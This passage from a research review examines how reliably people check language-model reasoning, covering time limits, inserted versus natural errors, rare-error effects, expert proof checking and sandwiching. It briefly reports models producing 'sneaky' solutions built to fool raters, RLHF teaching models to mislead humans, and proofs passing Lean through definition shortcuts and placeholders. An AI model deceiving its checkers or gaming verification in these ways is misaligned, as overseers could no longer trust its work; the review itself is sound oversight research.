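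The limit also penalises long solutions, whether or not they are clear. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), a study of people judging debates, excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute. Even at that speed, a rater can read only 300 words in 45 seconds, including the problem. Raters may therefore have run out of time on long solutions and had time on short ones to do the sum themselves. They were told they didn't need to, but the problems were for schoolchildren, and no group judged the answers without the solutions, so we can't tell how much of the raters' accuracy came from the text rather than their own arithmetic. Length can't explain the whole drop, since the late solutions were also close to nonsense, but a single 45-second limit doesn't show how much of it length explains.

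The team needed both correct and incorrect solutions to each problem, so it dropped problems with only one kind. In each round, the 128 solutions were all correct or all incorrect for about a third of the problems. If the team applied this rule to each model separately, a more accurate model would have lost more of its easy problems, so raters would have judged it on harder ones. The results also leave out problems that a model always gets wrong, where a user most needs to notice the error.

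#### The evidence on sneaky solutions

According to the paper, solutions are legible to people only if people accept the correct ones and can't be fooled by incorrect ones that look similar. The incorrect solutions in the main study were all failed attempts at correct ones, and none were "sneaky" solutions written to deceive. The study therefore tests whether people catch unintentional errors, but not whether they can resist deliberate deception, which soundness requires.

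The abstract reports that people became less accurate at judging sneaky solutions as training went on. This finding comes only from an earlier pilot with 10 raters and a one-minute limit, which Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. The raters saw the rounds in order over about a month, so they judged the later solutions after weeks of practice and, perhaps, boredom. Either can change accuracy a great deal. The accuracy of Pang and colleagues' timed readers, for example, rose from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last, probably because they found better ways to search. Practice should have made the later sneaky solutions easier to catch, so the real decline might be larger than the one measured. But if raters were tired, or had become readier to click "true", they would have missed more errors even if the solutions had stayed the same.

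If the decline is real, it counts against soundness, because it would mean that the game makes the prover better at deceiving people while also making the verifier harder to deceive. The pilot is too weak to establish this, and the paper has no other human evidence on the question.

### Studies that vary the limit

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have varied the time limit for people checking a language model's reasoning. Researchers set their own limit in each timed study. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) allowed 3 minutes for one task and 10 for another in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and nobody knows whether Kirchner and colleagues' result would hold at two minutes.

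Parrish and colleagues varied the time limit for judging human-written arguments. In a pilot, some judges complained that 60 seconds was too little time to read the arguments, so the team tried 90 and then 120. Accuracy hardly changed. The extra time helped most when judges had only the passage, which fits the idea that people use spare time to find the answer themselves. The limit may have had little effect because most people didn't need all the time they had. In the main study, half the judges who saw the arguments finished within 57 of their 90 seconds.

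*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer effect of time pressure. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of logical rules. Some of them saw a recommendation from a simulated AI, with a one-line explanation, before they answered. The recommendation was the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Among the people who saw it first, those with a countdown on the screen followed inferior and wrong recommendations more often than those without one (p = .008). The countdown suggested 60 seconds per puzzle, but people could take longer. If checking a model's reasoning works the same way, a false acceptance rate from a timed study will overstate the rate for users who aren't in a hurry.

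An earlier experiment by the same team, in which each person worked both with and without the countdown, found no clear increase (51% without it and 56% with it, p = .13). People who had worked with the countdown kept hurrying after it was removed. Heitz's advice to shuffle the deadlines may therefore not be enough, and giving different people different limits may be safer.

More time can even reverse which condition looks better. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read a set of documents and write an essay defending a decision. People who could use a language model from the start wrote better essays than those who began on their own when they had 10 minutes, but worse ones when they had 30. Writing an essay differs from checking a solution, but a team that tested only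 one limit and assumed the result held for the other would have been wrong.

### When time runs out

Timed studies also need a rule for unfinished items, and the rule affects the score. Kirchner et al. told raters to guess. Pang et al. and Parrish et al. counted a missing answer as wrong, which lowers accuracy but doesn't change how trusting people appear.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants reviewed court cases, with or without an AI assistant, and had 10 minutes to decide whether each case met a list of legal requirements. The website automatically marked anything unfinished as "satisfied". A slow reviewer would therefore seem to accept more cases that should fail, and to raise fewer false alarms, without having made those judgements. In signal detection terms, the rule shifts the criterion towards acceptance. Researchers can avoid this by recording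 timeouts separately and reporting the results with and without them.

Another option is to set no time limit and record how long people take. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) did this for several ways of displaying reasoning. People judged reasoning correctly 73.5% of the time when it was shown as ordinary text and 85.6% when it was shown as an interactive graph. They were also faster on average with the interactive formats, although chance could explain the difference in speed. This suggests that the graph's higher accuracy didn't come only from people spending longer on it.

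Recording time doesn't solve the problem of length, because longer texts take longer to read. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) varied the length of a model's output and acknowledges that it could not separate the effect of length from that of reading time. It suggests time limits as one way to do so. Recording time also doesn't stop people from skimming. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* addresses this with a minimum time instead of a maximum, so participants can't move on from a turn of the debate until they have had time to read it.

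## Do inserted errors stand in for the errors models really make?

To score whether readers find a faulty step, researchers have to know which step is faulty, so many insert the error themselves. They take reasoning they know to be sound, change one step, and mix the altered solutions with unaltered ones for people to check. This gives every item an exact label, but the results apply to ordinary use only if people catch inserted errors about as often as they catch the errors a model makes by itself.

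### Building an error-spotting task

When the division in the minibus problem is done correctly, 40 ÷ 12 = 3.33, which rounds up to 4 minibuses. A researcher could insert an error by changing 3.33 to 5.33. If they leave the answer at 4, a reader who hasn't checked the division may still notice that 5.33 doesn't round up to 4. If they carry the error through, the answer becomes 6, and the reader has to redo the division or realise that six minibuses would seat 72 people. The wrong number is the same in both versions, but it is probably harder to catch in the second.

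Someone then has to confirm that the edit worked, because a change may be harmless. *Tampered ML* (2026) inserts flaws into the designs of machine-learning experiments and checks them in two stages. Reviewers first see the original and altered designs side by side, without knowing which is which, and choose the sounder one or answer "unclear". After choosing, they learn what the flaw was and rate it as valid, ambiguous or invalid. Choosing first makes them less likely to rate a flaw as valid just because someone has pointed it out.

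The least a study can ask of raters is whether a solution contains an error. This is easy to score, but also easy to get right by luck. Suppose a rater really finds the error in a share k of the flawed solutions, and rejects a share g of the solutions in which they have found nothing, perhaps because something feels wrong. If each solution has n steps and the rater picks one at random when guessing:

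> detection rate = k + (1 − k) × g
>
> localisation rate = k + (1 − k) × g ÷ n

With k at 40%, g at 30% and five steps, the rater detects 58% of the errors but locates only 44%. Asking the rater to identify the wrong step removes most of the credit for guessing.

The untouched solutions offer another way to remove it. They contain no error to find, so the rater's false alarm rate on them is g, and researchers can work back to k:

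> k = (detection rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate)

Here that is (58 − 30) ÷ (100 − 30), or 40%. The formula assumes that people either find the error or notice nothing, and that they never mistake a sound step for a faulty one. Real readers don't always fit these assumptions. But if a study asks only for a verdict and includes no untouched solutions, researchers can't distinguish readers who detect errors from those who tend to call any solution wrong.

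Researchers can also ask the rater to correct the error. Replacing 5.33 with 3.33 shows that the rater did the division, whereas a rater who only points at 5.33 may just have thought it looked odd. Corrections take longer to collect and mark, and some teams don't ask for them. Lim and colleagues instead have readers name the step and then pick the type of error from a list.

### Inserted errors in journal articles

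Medical journals have tested their reviewers by inserting errors into papers. In a 1998 trial, Godlee et al. added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Hiding the authors' names and asking reviewers to sign their reports did not change this average.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. On average, reviewers reported 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). Training some of the reviewers after the first paper had only a slight effect.

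These figures may understate what the reviewers noticed, since reviews don't list every fault, and a reviewer who has found two fatal ones may see no point in looking for a third. But many of the misses seem to have been real. Reviewers who didn't recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, and under 40% of them mentioned the error that reviewers caught most often, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. It is unlikely that many of them noticed it but left it out of their reviews.

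Nobody had asked these reviewers to say where the error was. In most studies of model reasoning, participants have to do that for a text of a few lines, so the studies measure how well people check when they know that checking is the task.

### The interactive graph study

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, by Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, is one such study. They recruited 129 undergraduates and excluded four who averaged under 20 seconds or over 400 seconds per question, leaving 125. Each participant judged ten solutions to grade-school maths problems and identified the faulty step in any solution they rejected.

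The errors came from an existing dataset with nine labelled types of mistake, including wrong arithmetic, a wrong value taken from the question, a missing step and a failed unit conversion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet only converted the solutions into the displays that participants saw. So no participant judged a mistake a model had made while trying to solve the problem.

Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned each person to see the reasoning as ordinary text, as highlighted text that appeared one step at a time, as lines of pseudo-code, or as a graph in which operations link the quantities.

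| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step named | Mean seconds per solution (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 (40.9) |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 (35.8) |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 (37.9) |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 (41.4) |

All three interactive formats beat ordinary text on both verdicts and localisation (p < .05 after correction for multiple comparisons), but didn't differ significantly from one another in accuracy. The paper's text gives no numerical confidence intervals. If we treat every verdict as independent, with about 31 people per format and ten verdicts each, the graph's 12.1-point advantage has a rough 95% interval of 6 to 18 points. If the standard deviations for time describe differences between people, the graph's 6.8-second saving has an interval of about −14 to 27 seconds,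 so it could easily be chance.

The paper also reports the same test statistic, H(3) = 13.12, for verdicts, localisation and time. Three different measurements would almost never give identical values, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The value for time is the most doubtful, because no two formats differed significantly in speed.

#### Nine wrong solutions out of ten

Each participant saw nine flawed solutions and one correct one. Someone who marked all ten "incorrect" without reading them would have scored 90%, above the average in any of the four groups. The abstract describes 85.6% as an error detection rate, but it is the share of correct verdicts on all the solutions, including the correct one.

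Zhou and colleagues collected little data on false alarms. Each person judged one correct solution, giving about 31 verdicts per format, and the results appear only as bars in a chart. If 20% of those verdicts were false alarms, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. The team explains that a balanced design with all nine error types would have needed 18 solutions per person, which they feared would tire participants. They could instead have shown each person five of the error types and five correct solutions.

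The interactive formats seem to have helped people find these errors. The verdicts alone could also be explained by people becoming readier to say "incorrect", but the localisation scores largely rule this out. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a random guess at the step would be right 14 to 25% of the time, and a few more guesses could not have raised localisation by 19 points.

The interactive formats may help less with other errors. They all had a panel that listed the quantities in the problem and used colours to link each one to the places where it appeared in the solution. This makes it easy to catch a wrong value taken from the question, but it would be less useful if the model had misunderstood the question and then used every value consistently.

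### Errors that models make on their own

*QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) tested people on real mistakes made by a model, although the model is now very old. The 354 raters saw a question, a Wikipedia passage and a highlighted answer, and judged whether the answer was right. For example, one passage says that Hayao Miyazaki wrote and directed the film *Howl's Moving Castle*, which is based on a novel by Diana Wynne Jones. If the question is who wrote the film, "Diana Wynne Jones" is a tempting wrong answer.

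The 50 wrong answers were the model's own guesses. The 50 right answers were reference answers to questions where the model had not committed to an answer. Lamm and colleagues chose these questions to make the task hard enough. One group of raters saw only the highlighted answer. Another also saw the sentence it came from, and a third also saw which phrases in the question and the passage referred to the same thing.

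Raters recognised over 90% of the right answers in every group, but they were much worse at catching the wrong ones. Those who saw the fullest explanation accepted 50% of the wrong answers, and those who saw only the highlighted answer accepted about 55%, judging by the published averages. Some wrong answers were also much harder to judge than others, and far more raters misjudged the hardest ones than misjudged any right answer.

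These raters missed many more errors than the undergraduates in Zhou and colleagues' study. But they were reading passages rather than checking arithmetic, and the share of wrong items was different, so the gap doesn't show that natural errors are harder to catch. Lamm and colleagues' study was also only partly natural, because they made the explanations by hand to imitate a model that didn't exist.

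#### Inserted and natural bugs in the same study

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) covers both inserted errors and errors that models really made. The team, at OpenAI, trained a model to write critiques of code and compared it with contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes over each review.

Contractors created the inserted bugs by editing code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. McAleese and colleagues asked them to make sure a model critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs subtler. The natural bugs came from ChatGPT's ordinary training data, in cases where a rater had given the code a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

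The inserted bugs were more severe on average than the natural ones, and contractors found them harder to catch. But the team had deliberately made its inserted bugs hard, and a person had already found every natural bug in the comparison, so the result doesn't show that studies with inserted errors underestimate how well people check. The natural bugs that nobody noticed matter most for oversight, and the comparison leaves them out.

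McAleese and colleagues found signs that such errors are common. They ran their critic on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second contractor who rated "flawless" answers without a critique gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, and reading a critique can lead people to see a problem that isn't there.

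In a side experiment, the team used automatic tests, rather than people, to find the natural errors in many ChatGPT solutions to competition programming problems. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the working solution from a pair, without running the code, and they did worse as the problems got harder. Test suites can miss bugs too, but not because the bugs look plausible to a reader. Most reasoning has no equivalent of a test suite, which is a large part of why researchers insert errors.

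### Are inserted errors too tidy?

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have shown people both inserted and natural errors in a model's reasoning and compared how often they caught each kind. The closest evidence is about how the errors look or how models handle them.

An inserted error can stand out from the text around it. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a model inserted contradictions into scientific papers. Human raters read 50 of these contradictions and judged that 34% did not flow from the neighbouring sentences and 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. A reader who notices an awkward transition can find the error without understanding why it is wrong. Some awkwardness may be unavoidable, though, because a contradiction disrupts a passage even when it is well written.

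Inserted errors may each look natural and still differ from real errors in their mix of types. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 83.7% of model-written faulty programs for students' work. They also rated the model's errors as more plausible than the real ones, 4.27 against 3.78, because the model mostly wrote textbook mistakes, each with one clear cause. Faulty conditions made up 46.4% of the model's errors, and off-by-one and similar boundary errors made up another 21.9%, whereas 28.3% of the real students' programs fitted none of the named categories. Asking people whether an inserted error looks real would not have revealed this difference.

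Errors in reasoning may differ in the same way. When a model uses an operation without checking that its conditions hold, the most common flaw in Mang and colleagues' catalogue, the page may contain no wrong number for a reader to spot. McAleese and colleagues also note that a complex bug can be spread over many lines, a case they did not study. A task in which readers must find "the faulty step" excludes such errors.

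Filtering can further distort the mix of error types. *FLAWS* (2025) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro insert errors into scientific papers, then filtered the results in several stages. The filters removed some types much more often than others.

Skill at finding one mix of errors may not carry over to another. When McAleese and colleagues trained their critic mainly on inserted bugs, it learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among those bugs. People who practise on inserted errors might also learn to overlook the rarer types, but the study didn't test this.

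When a task is narrow enough, researchers can check how closely inserted errors match the ones models make. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) collected 100 multiplication traces in which a model had made its own calculation errors. Nearly all of those exact errors were also among the roughly 100,000 that the researchers had inserted for training, yet training on the inserted errors did not teach models to correct themselves. The study tested models, not people, but its result is a reason not to assume that matching errors are interchangeable.

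### When errors are rare, people miss more of them

Half of the items were wrong in the studies by Palod, Kirchner and Lamm and their colleagues, and 90% were wrong in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Someone who uses a good model may see one wrong answer in fifty. Scores such as balanced accuracy correct for the share of wrong items, but they can't correct for people behaving differently when errors are rare.

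Psychologists have found such a change, which they call the prevalence effect. In the best-known demonstration, a visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one batch and missed far fewer of the cancers than the service had.

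Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied people who label data for training AI systems. Students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy, and knew what share was cancerous. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. As cancerous cells became more common, people missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms. We would expect this pattern if rarity shifts people's criterion, making them more willing to call a cell healthy.

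Adding more people doesn't solve the problem. If each of three people independently has a chance p of catching an error, a majority vote catches it with probability:

> p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Majority voting raises accuracy when most people are right and lowers it when most are wrong. If three people judge independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 78% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, the majority is right only 22% of the time. In the 10% condition, the miss rate rose as Epping and colleagues added more votes.

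All these experiments used images, which people usually judge quickly and in large numbers. People checking a proof may behave differently. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised an AI agent that wrote code, and some of its work contained defects that caused no visible failure. Right after a task the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 such defects. When one correct task came between the failure and the defect, they fixed 1 of 11. The numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive, but it fits the idea that people check less carefully when they haven't seen an error recently.

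Frequent errors don't always make raters suspicious. Lamm and colleagues told their raters that the system was wrong about half the time, and the raters still accepted about 71% of its answers. A user who rarely sees an error has even less reason to reject an answer, so balanced studies are more likely to underestimate false acceptance in everyday use than to overestimate it.

Epping and colleagues tested a partial remedy with 290 users of a medical labelling app. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images. The app mixed in images with known answers and told users whether they had judged those correctly. When 50% of these known images showed cancerous cells, rather than 20%, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. A company could mix solutions with inserted errors into its raters' work in the same way. However, *Reducing the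 low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) warns that the effect has persisted through most attempts to reduce it.

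## Do experts check reasoning better than novices?

In the studies so far, most of the people who checked a model's reasoning were students or hired raters. A company might expect its own specialists to do better. But "expert" can mean at least three things, and what a study measures depends on which meaning it uses.

An expert may be someone who can solve the problem alone, someone trained in the field, or someone with practice at checking, such as a referee or exam marker. Someone who can solve the problem may judge the final answer without using the model's reasoning. Someone trained in the field knows which steps need a justification and which facts a writer can take for granted. A person can have one of these kinds of expertise without the others. For example, a former olympiad contestant may solve problems quickly without ever having marked anyone's work, and a journal referee often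 reads proofs they could not have found themselves.

Mathematical proofs help to separate solving from checking. Someone deciding whether an argument proves a theorem has to read the argument, even if they already know the theorem is true or could prove it themselves.

### Undergraduates and mathematicians on the same proofs

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, gave eight undergraduates four short arguments that earlier students had written. Each argument was meant to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. Only one of the four arguments proves this. Another goes straight from assuming that n² is a multiple of 3 to n = 3m, which is what it has to prove.

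The undergraduates went through the arguments twice and could revise their verdicts. At first, 46% of their judgements were correct, and by the end 81% were. Selden and Selden compare the first figure to chance, and later papers repeat that the students performed at chance level. But 9 of the first 32 judgements were "unsure", which counted as not correct. When the students did choose a verdict, they were right 15 times out of 23 (65%), which is better than 46% but could still be luck.

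By the end of the interviews, all eight students accepted the valid proof, but they also accepted invalid ones in 6 of 24 cases. The interviewer, who also taught their course, had answered general questions about how proofs work and kept them thinking, but never told them whether an argument was valid. Two students rejected the argument that assumes its conclusion on first reading, and seven did by the end. Some of the early mistakes therefore probably came from stopping too soon rather than from a lack of knowledge.

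In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) showed the same four arguments and two others to 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians at a British university. Participants had no time limit, and a camera in the screen tracked their eyes.

| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Undergraduates who accepted it (of 18) |
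|---|---|---|
| 1. Muddled algebra | 0 | 9 |
| 2. The proof Selden and Selden call valid | 7 | 11 |
| 3. Skips the key justification | 5 | 4 |
| 4. Assumes its conclusion | 0 | 11 |
| 5. Calculus, with unstated assumptions | 6 | 11 |
| 6. Relies on a false claim about primes | 0 | 8 |

Arguments 1, 4 and 6 contain clear mistakes. The undergraduates wrongly accepted these 52% of the time, and the mathematicians never did. The two groups didn't differ significantly in reading time, so extra time is unlikely to explain such a large gap. On argument 2, though, the mathematicians had no advantage. Five of the 12 rejected it, about the same share as the undergraduates.

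The mathematicians spent 45% of their reading time on formulae, compared with 55% for the undergraduates. They also moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. On argument 6, they did this especially where a line needed a justification that the text left out. That argument is meant to prove that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. This is false for 9, whose only prime factor is 3, but a reader who checks only the algebra will miss the error. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians put more effort into working out why each line follows from the last, although eye movements show only where people look, not what they think.

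### Where mathematicians disagree

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight mathematicians to think aloud as they checked Selden and Selden's four arguments and up to four harder ones. Between them, they read 225 assertions they could have questioned, and accepted 122 immediately without comment. They were unsure of another 77 at first but then convinced themselves, in 19 cases only by trying examples. One mathematician tried a single case, 3² + 1 = 10, and accepted that 3 raised to any even power, plus 1, leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8.

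An expert who calls a proof valid may not have verified every line, and may already have been fairly sure that the claim was true. Experts' accounts of how they read may also be unreliable. Several of Weber's mathematicians said they skim a proof for its overall structure before going through the details, but Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians had on average used half their reading time before they first looked at the last line.

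Weber's participants disagreed most about the argument that skips a justification, going straight from n × n = 3x to "3 divides n". All eight saw that a standard theorem about prime numbers would fill the gap, but they didn't know whether the student's course had covered it, and so whether the student could leave it out. Five of them rejected the argument, as did seven of Inglis and Alcock's 12.

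Pointing out an overlooked mistake can settle a disagreement about a proof, but disagreements about what a proof may leave out are harder to resolve. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Those who accepted it usually kept to their verdict after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Stubbornness may explain some of this, but the result suggests that they were applying a different standard.

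*The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports that nine mathematicians evaluated identical arguments differently depending on whether they thought a student or a fellow mathematician had written them. Telling raters that a model wrote a proof might also change their verdicts.

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. There was a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid, but the mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and one that relied on a computer.

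#### What disagreement does to the ground truth

If researchers scored raters on Inglis and Alcock's materials, with argument 2 labelled correct and arguments 1, 4 and 6 labelled incorrect, the mathematicians' balanced accuracy would be 79% and the undergraduates' 55%. The mathematicians would fall short of 100% only because five of them rejected argument 2. One explained that the student had most of the ingredients but hadn't put them in the right order. That rejection would count as a false alarm in a study of finding errors, though it is reasonable if raters are judging whether a proof is good enough to hand in.

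Researchers therefore need to choose a standard before they can assign a label. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses two. For olympiad solutions, omitting a nontrivial argument counts as a substantial fault, even if the intended strategy is clear. For research-level proofs, the same omission counts as minor if the solution states the claim and gives a coherent route to it. The same proof could fail the first standard and pass the second.

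### How well do experts agree about proofs written by models?

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges mark 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. Most of the problems came from mathematics competitions for school students. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it, so the team chose them mainly for their ability to solve such problems.

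Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

> agreement = (1 − p)² + p²

Setting this to 0.904 gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. The true rate may be higher, because the formula is valid only if the judges err independently, and two judges can agree because both overlooked the same subtle error. Most of the disagreements Dekoninck and colleagues reviewed came from overlooked errors, which clearer instructions could not have prevented.

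Errors in the labels also distort the scores of the people being tested. If a share e of the labels is wrong and a rater's true accuracy is q, their measured accuracy will be:

> measured accuracy = q × (1 − e) + (1 − q) × e

If the judges get 5% of the labels wrong, a perfect rater scores 95%, because their correct answers on those items are marked wrong. A rater who is right 90% of the time scores 86%.

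Agreement is lower when experts have to give grades instead of a simple verdict. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded 48 of the altered solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade to 58% and were within one point on 85%. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), experts whose grades were more than one point apart had to resolve the difference by discussion. This gives each proof a single grade, but that grade no longer shows how hard the proof was to judge.

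#### Research-level proofs

In research mathematics, even finding qualified raters is difficult. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one. Two or three referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection.

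The organisers told referees to class a revision as minor rather than major if they would trust a mathematician in the area to fix the error and wouldn't need to check the fix themselves. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution in the top two categories.

The referees often found that solutions explained routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones. Some solutions cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. Someone who only spot-checks such a proof will probably overrate it.

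The referees also seem to have disagreed often. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned their reports into a test for automatic checkers. It left out one system, whose proofs had many errors, and kept only the solutions on which referees agreed. Only 16 of 29 or 30 solutions remained, so the referees apparently disagreed about nearly half.

Keeping only the proofs that experts agreed on gives cleaner labels, but it removes the ones they found hardest to judge. A checker will probably score better on the remaining 16 than on the full set. Only three of the 16 are correct, which is too few to measure a false alarm rate.

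A wrong proof also takes up the time of the few people able to read it. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes how First Proof's third round, in October 2026, accounted for this by allowing negative scores for incorrect solutions. A blank page or an openly partial result received zero for correctness.

### What proof-checking software takes over

Software can now do part of this work. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that one of its internal models had proved. The model also wrote the proofs in Lean, a formal proof language with a small program, the kernel, that checks that every step follows from the definitions and assumptions. Once a proof passes, people don't have to look for invalid steps in it.

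People still have to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims, because software that verifies a proof can't rule out a mistake in translating the claim into formal language, as *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) points out. They also have to look for loopholes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. In another case, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs that Lean had accepted, because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result.

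Many results have no formal proof. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's public mathematics repository have been formalised in Lean.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of the ten August results, all from their own review project. None reports a confirmed error in a main result that still stands. But the assessments differ in depth, and a reviewer may find no error because they could not check everything. For example, two reviewers of the same chapter found no mistake, but one asked for major revisions because the analysis was too compressed to verify.

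One of the project's early audits wrongly reported that a proof about quantum information had confused success with failure. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned a probability of failure into a probability of success. The objection was plausible for the formula the auditor saw.

In other cases, reviewers missed real mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checker called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, on questions such as the Kakeya problem in four dimensions. OpenAI's internal review had missed them all. Experts confirmed the mistakes after OSVerify pointed them out, and the main conclusions survived revision. A study that used the internal review as ground truth would have labelled all eleven preprints correct.

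Mathematicians don't usually treat one round of review as final. Greiffenhagen (2023) describes publication in a peer-reviewed journal as often only the first step, after which a result gains acceptance by holding up over time and being useful to others. Researchers studying raters can rarely wait that long for their labels.

### Sandwiching

When experts can judge answers that novices can't, researchers can use the gap to test ways of supervising a model. In a method called sandwiching, they choose a task on which the model is better than the novices but worse than the experts. The novices try to reach the right answer with the model's help but without the experts' help. At the end, the experts' answers serve as the ground truth. If the novices do well, the way they used the model may also work when nobody knows more than the model does.

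Bowman and colleagues (2022) ran an early version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants chatted with an unreliable language model while answering multiple-choice exam questions and questions about long passages they had little time to read. They did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it. The experiment showed that people can get useful help from a more knowledgeable model without adopting all its mistakes, though the models of 2022 were far weaker than today's.

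The method depends on labels that are more reliable than the model. If the model is better than the experts, researchers can't assume that it is wrong whenever it disagrees with them. Scoring novices against the experts' labels would also mark them wrong when they correctly agree with the model.

First Proof partly avoids this difficulty because the people who contributed its problems already had solutions. But one system solved a problem about random processes in a new way, so referees had to judge that proof on its own merits. OpenAI's August results had no earlier solution to compare against.

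Researchers can still run sandwiching experiments with weaker models, or on tasks where a computer can confirm the answer. They then have to assume that what helps a novice supervise a stronger model will also help an expert supervise a model stronger than the expert. This assumption could fail if the model supervised by the expert makes different kinds of mistakes. It could also fail if the method relied on the novice looking up facts, because the expert may need facts that nobody has established yet.

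### When results from novices carry over to experts

Results from novices are most likely to apply to experts who, like the novices, can't check an answer by producing their own. A specialist reading a proof they could not have found shares this limitation with the high-school graduates in Palod and colleagues' study. Expertise also doesn't protect people from every cause of error. Radiologists, like novices, miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare.

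Results from novices are least likely to carry over to experts when experts have learned to catch the error being tested. In Inglis and Alcock's study, undergraduates accepted about half of the clearly flawed proofs while mathematicians accepted none, so testing only the undergraduates would have overstated how often experts accept such proofs. An aid that helps novices may also do little for experts. For example, a mathematician who already looks back and forth between lines may not need the links in Zhou and colleagues' interactive displays, though Zhou and colleagues didn't test this.

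The size of the experts' advantage is also hard to predict. The mathematicians got a perfect score on arguments short enough to fit on a screen, with mistakes that Inglis and Alcock call clear. The errors in OpenAI's eleven preprints were harder to find, and the company's own review missed them.

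## Do readers' ratings and preferences predict their accuracy?

Readers' ratings are a popular proxy for verification accuracy because they are cheap to collect and need no ground truth. A company can ask millions of users how clear, helpful or trustworthy an answer was without checking whether the answer was correct. Developers also often have preference data already, because they train models on it.

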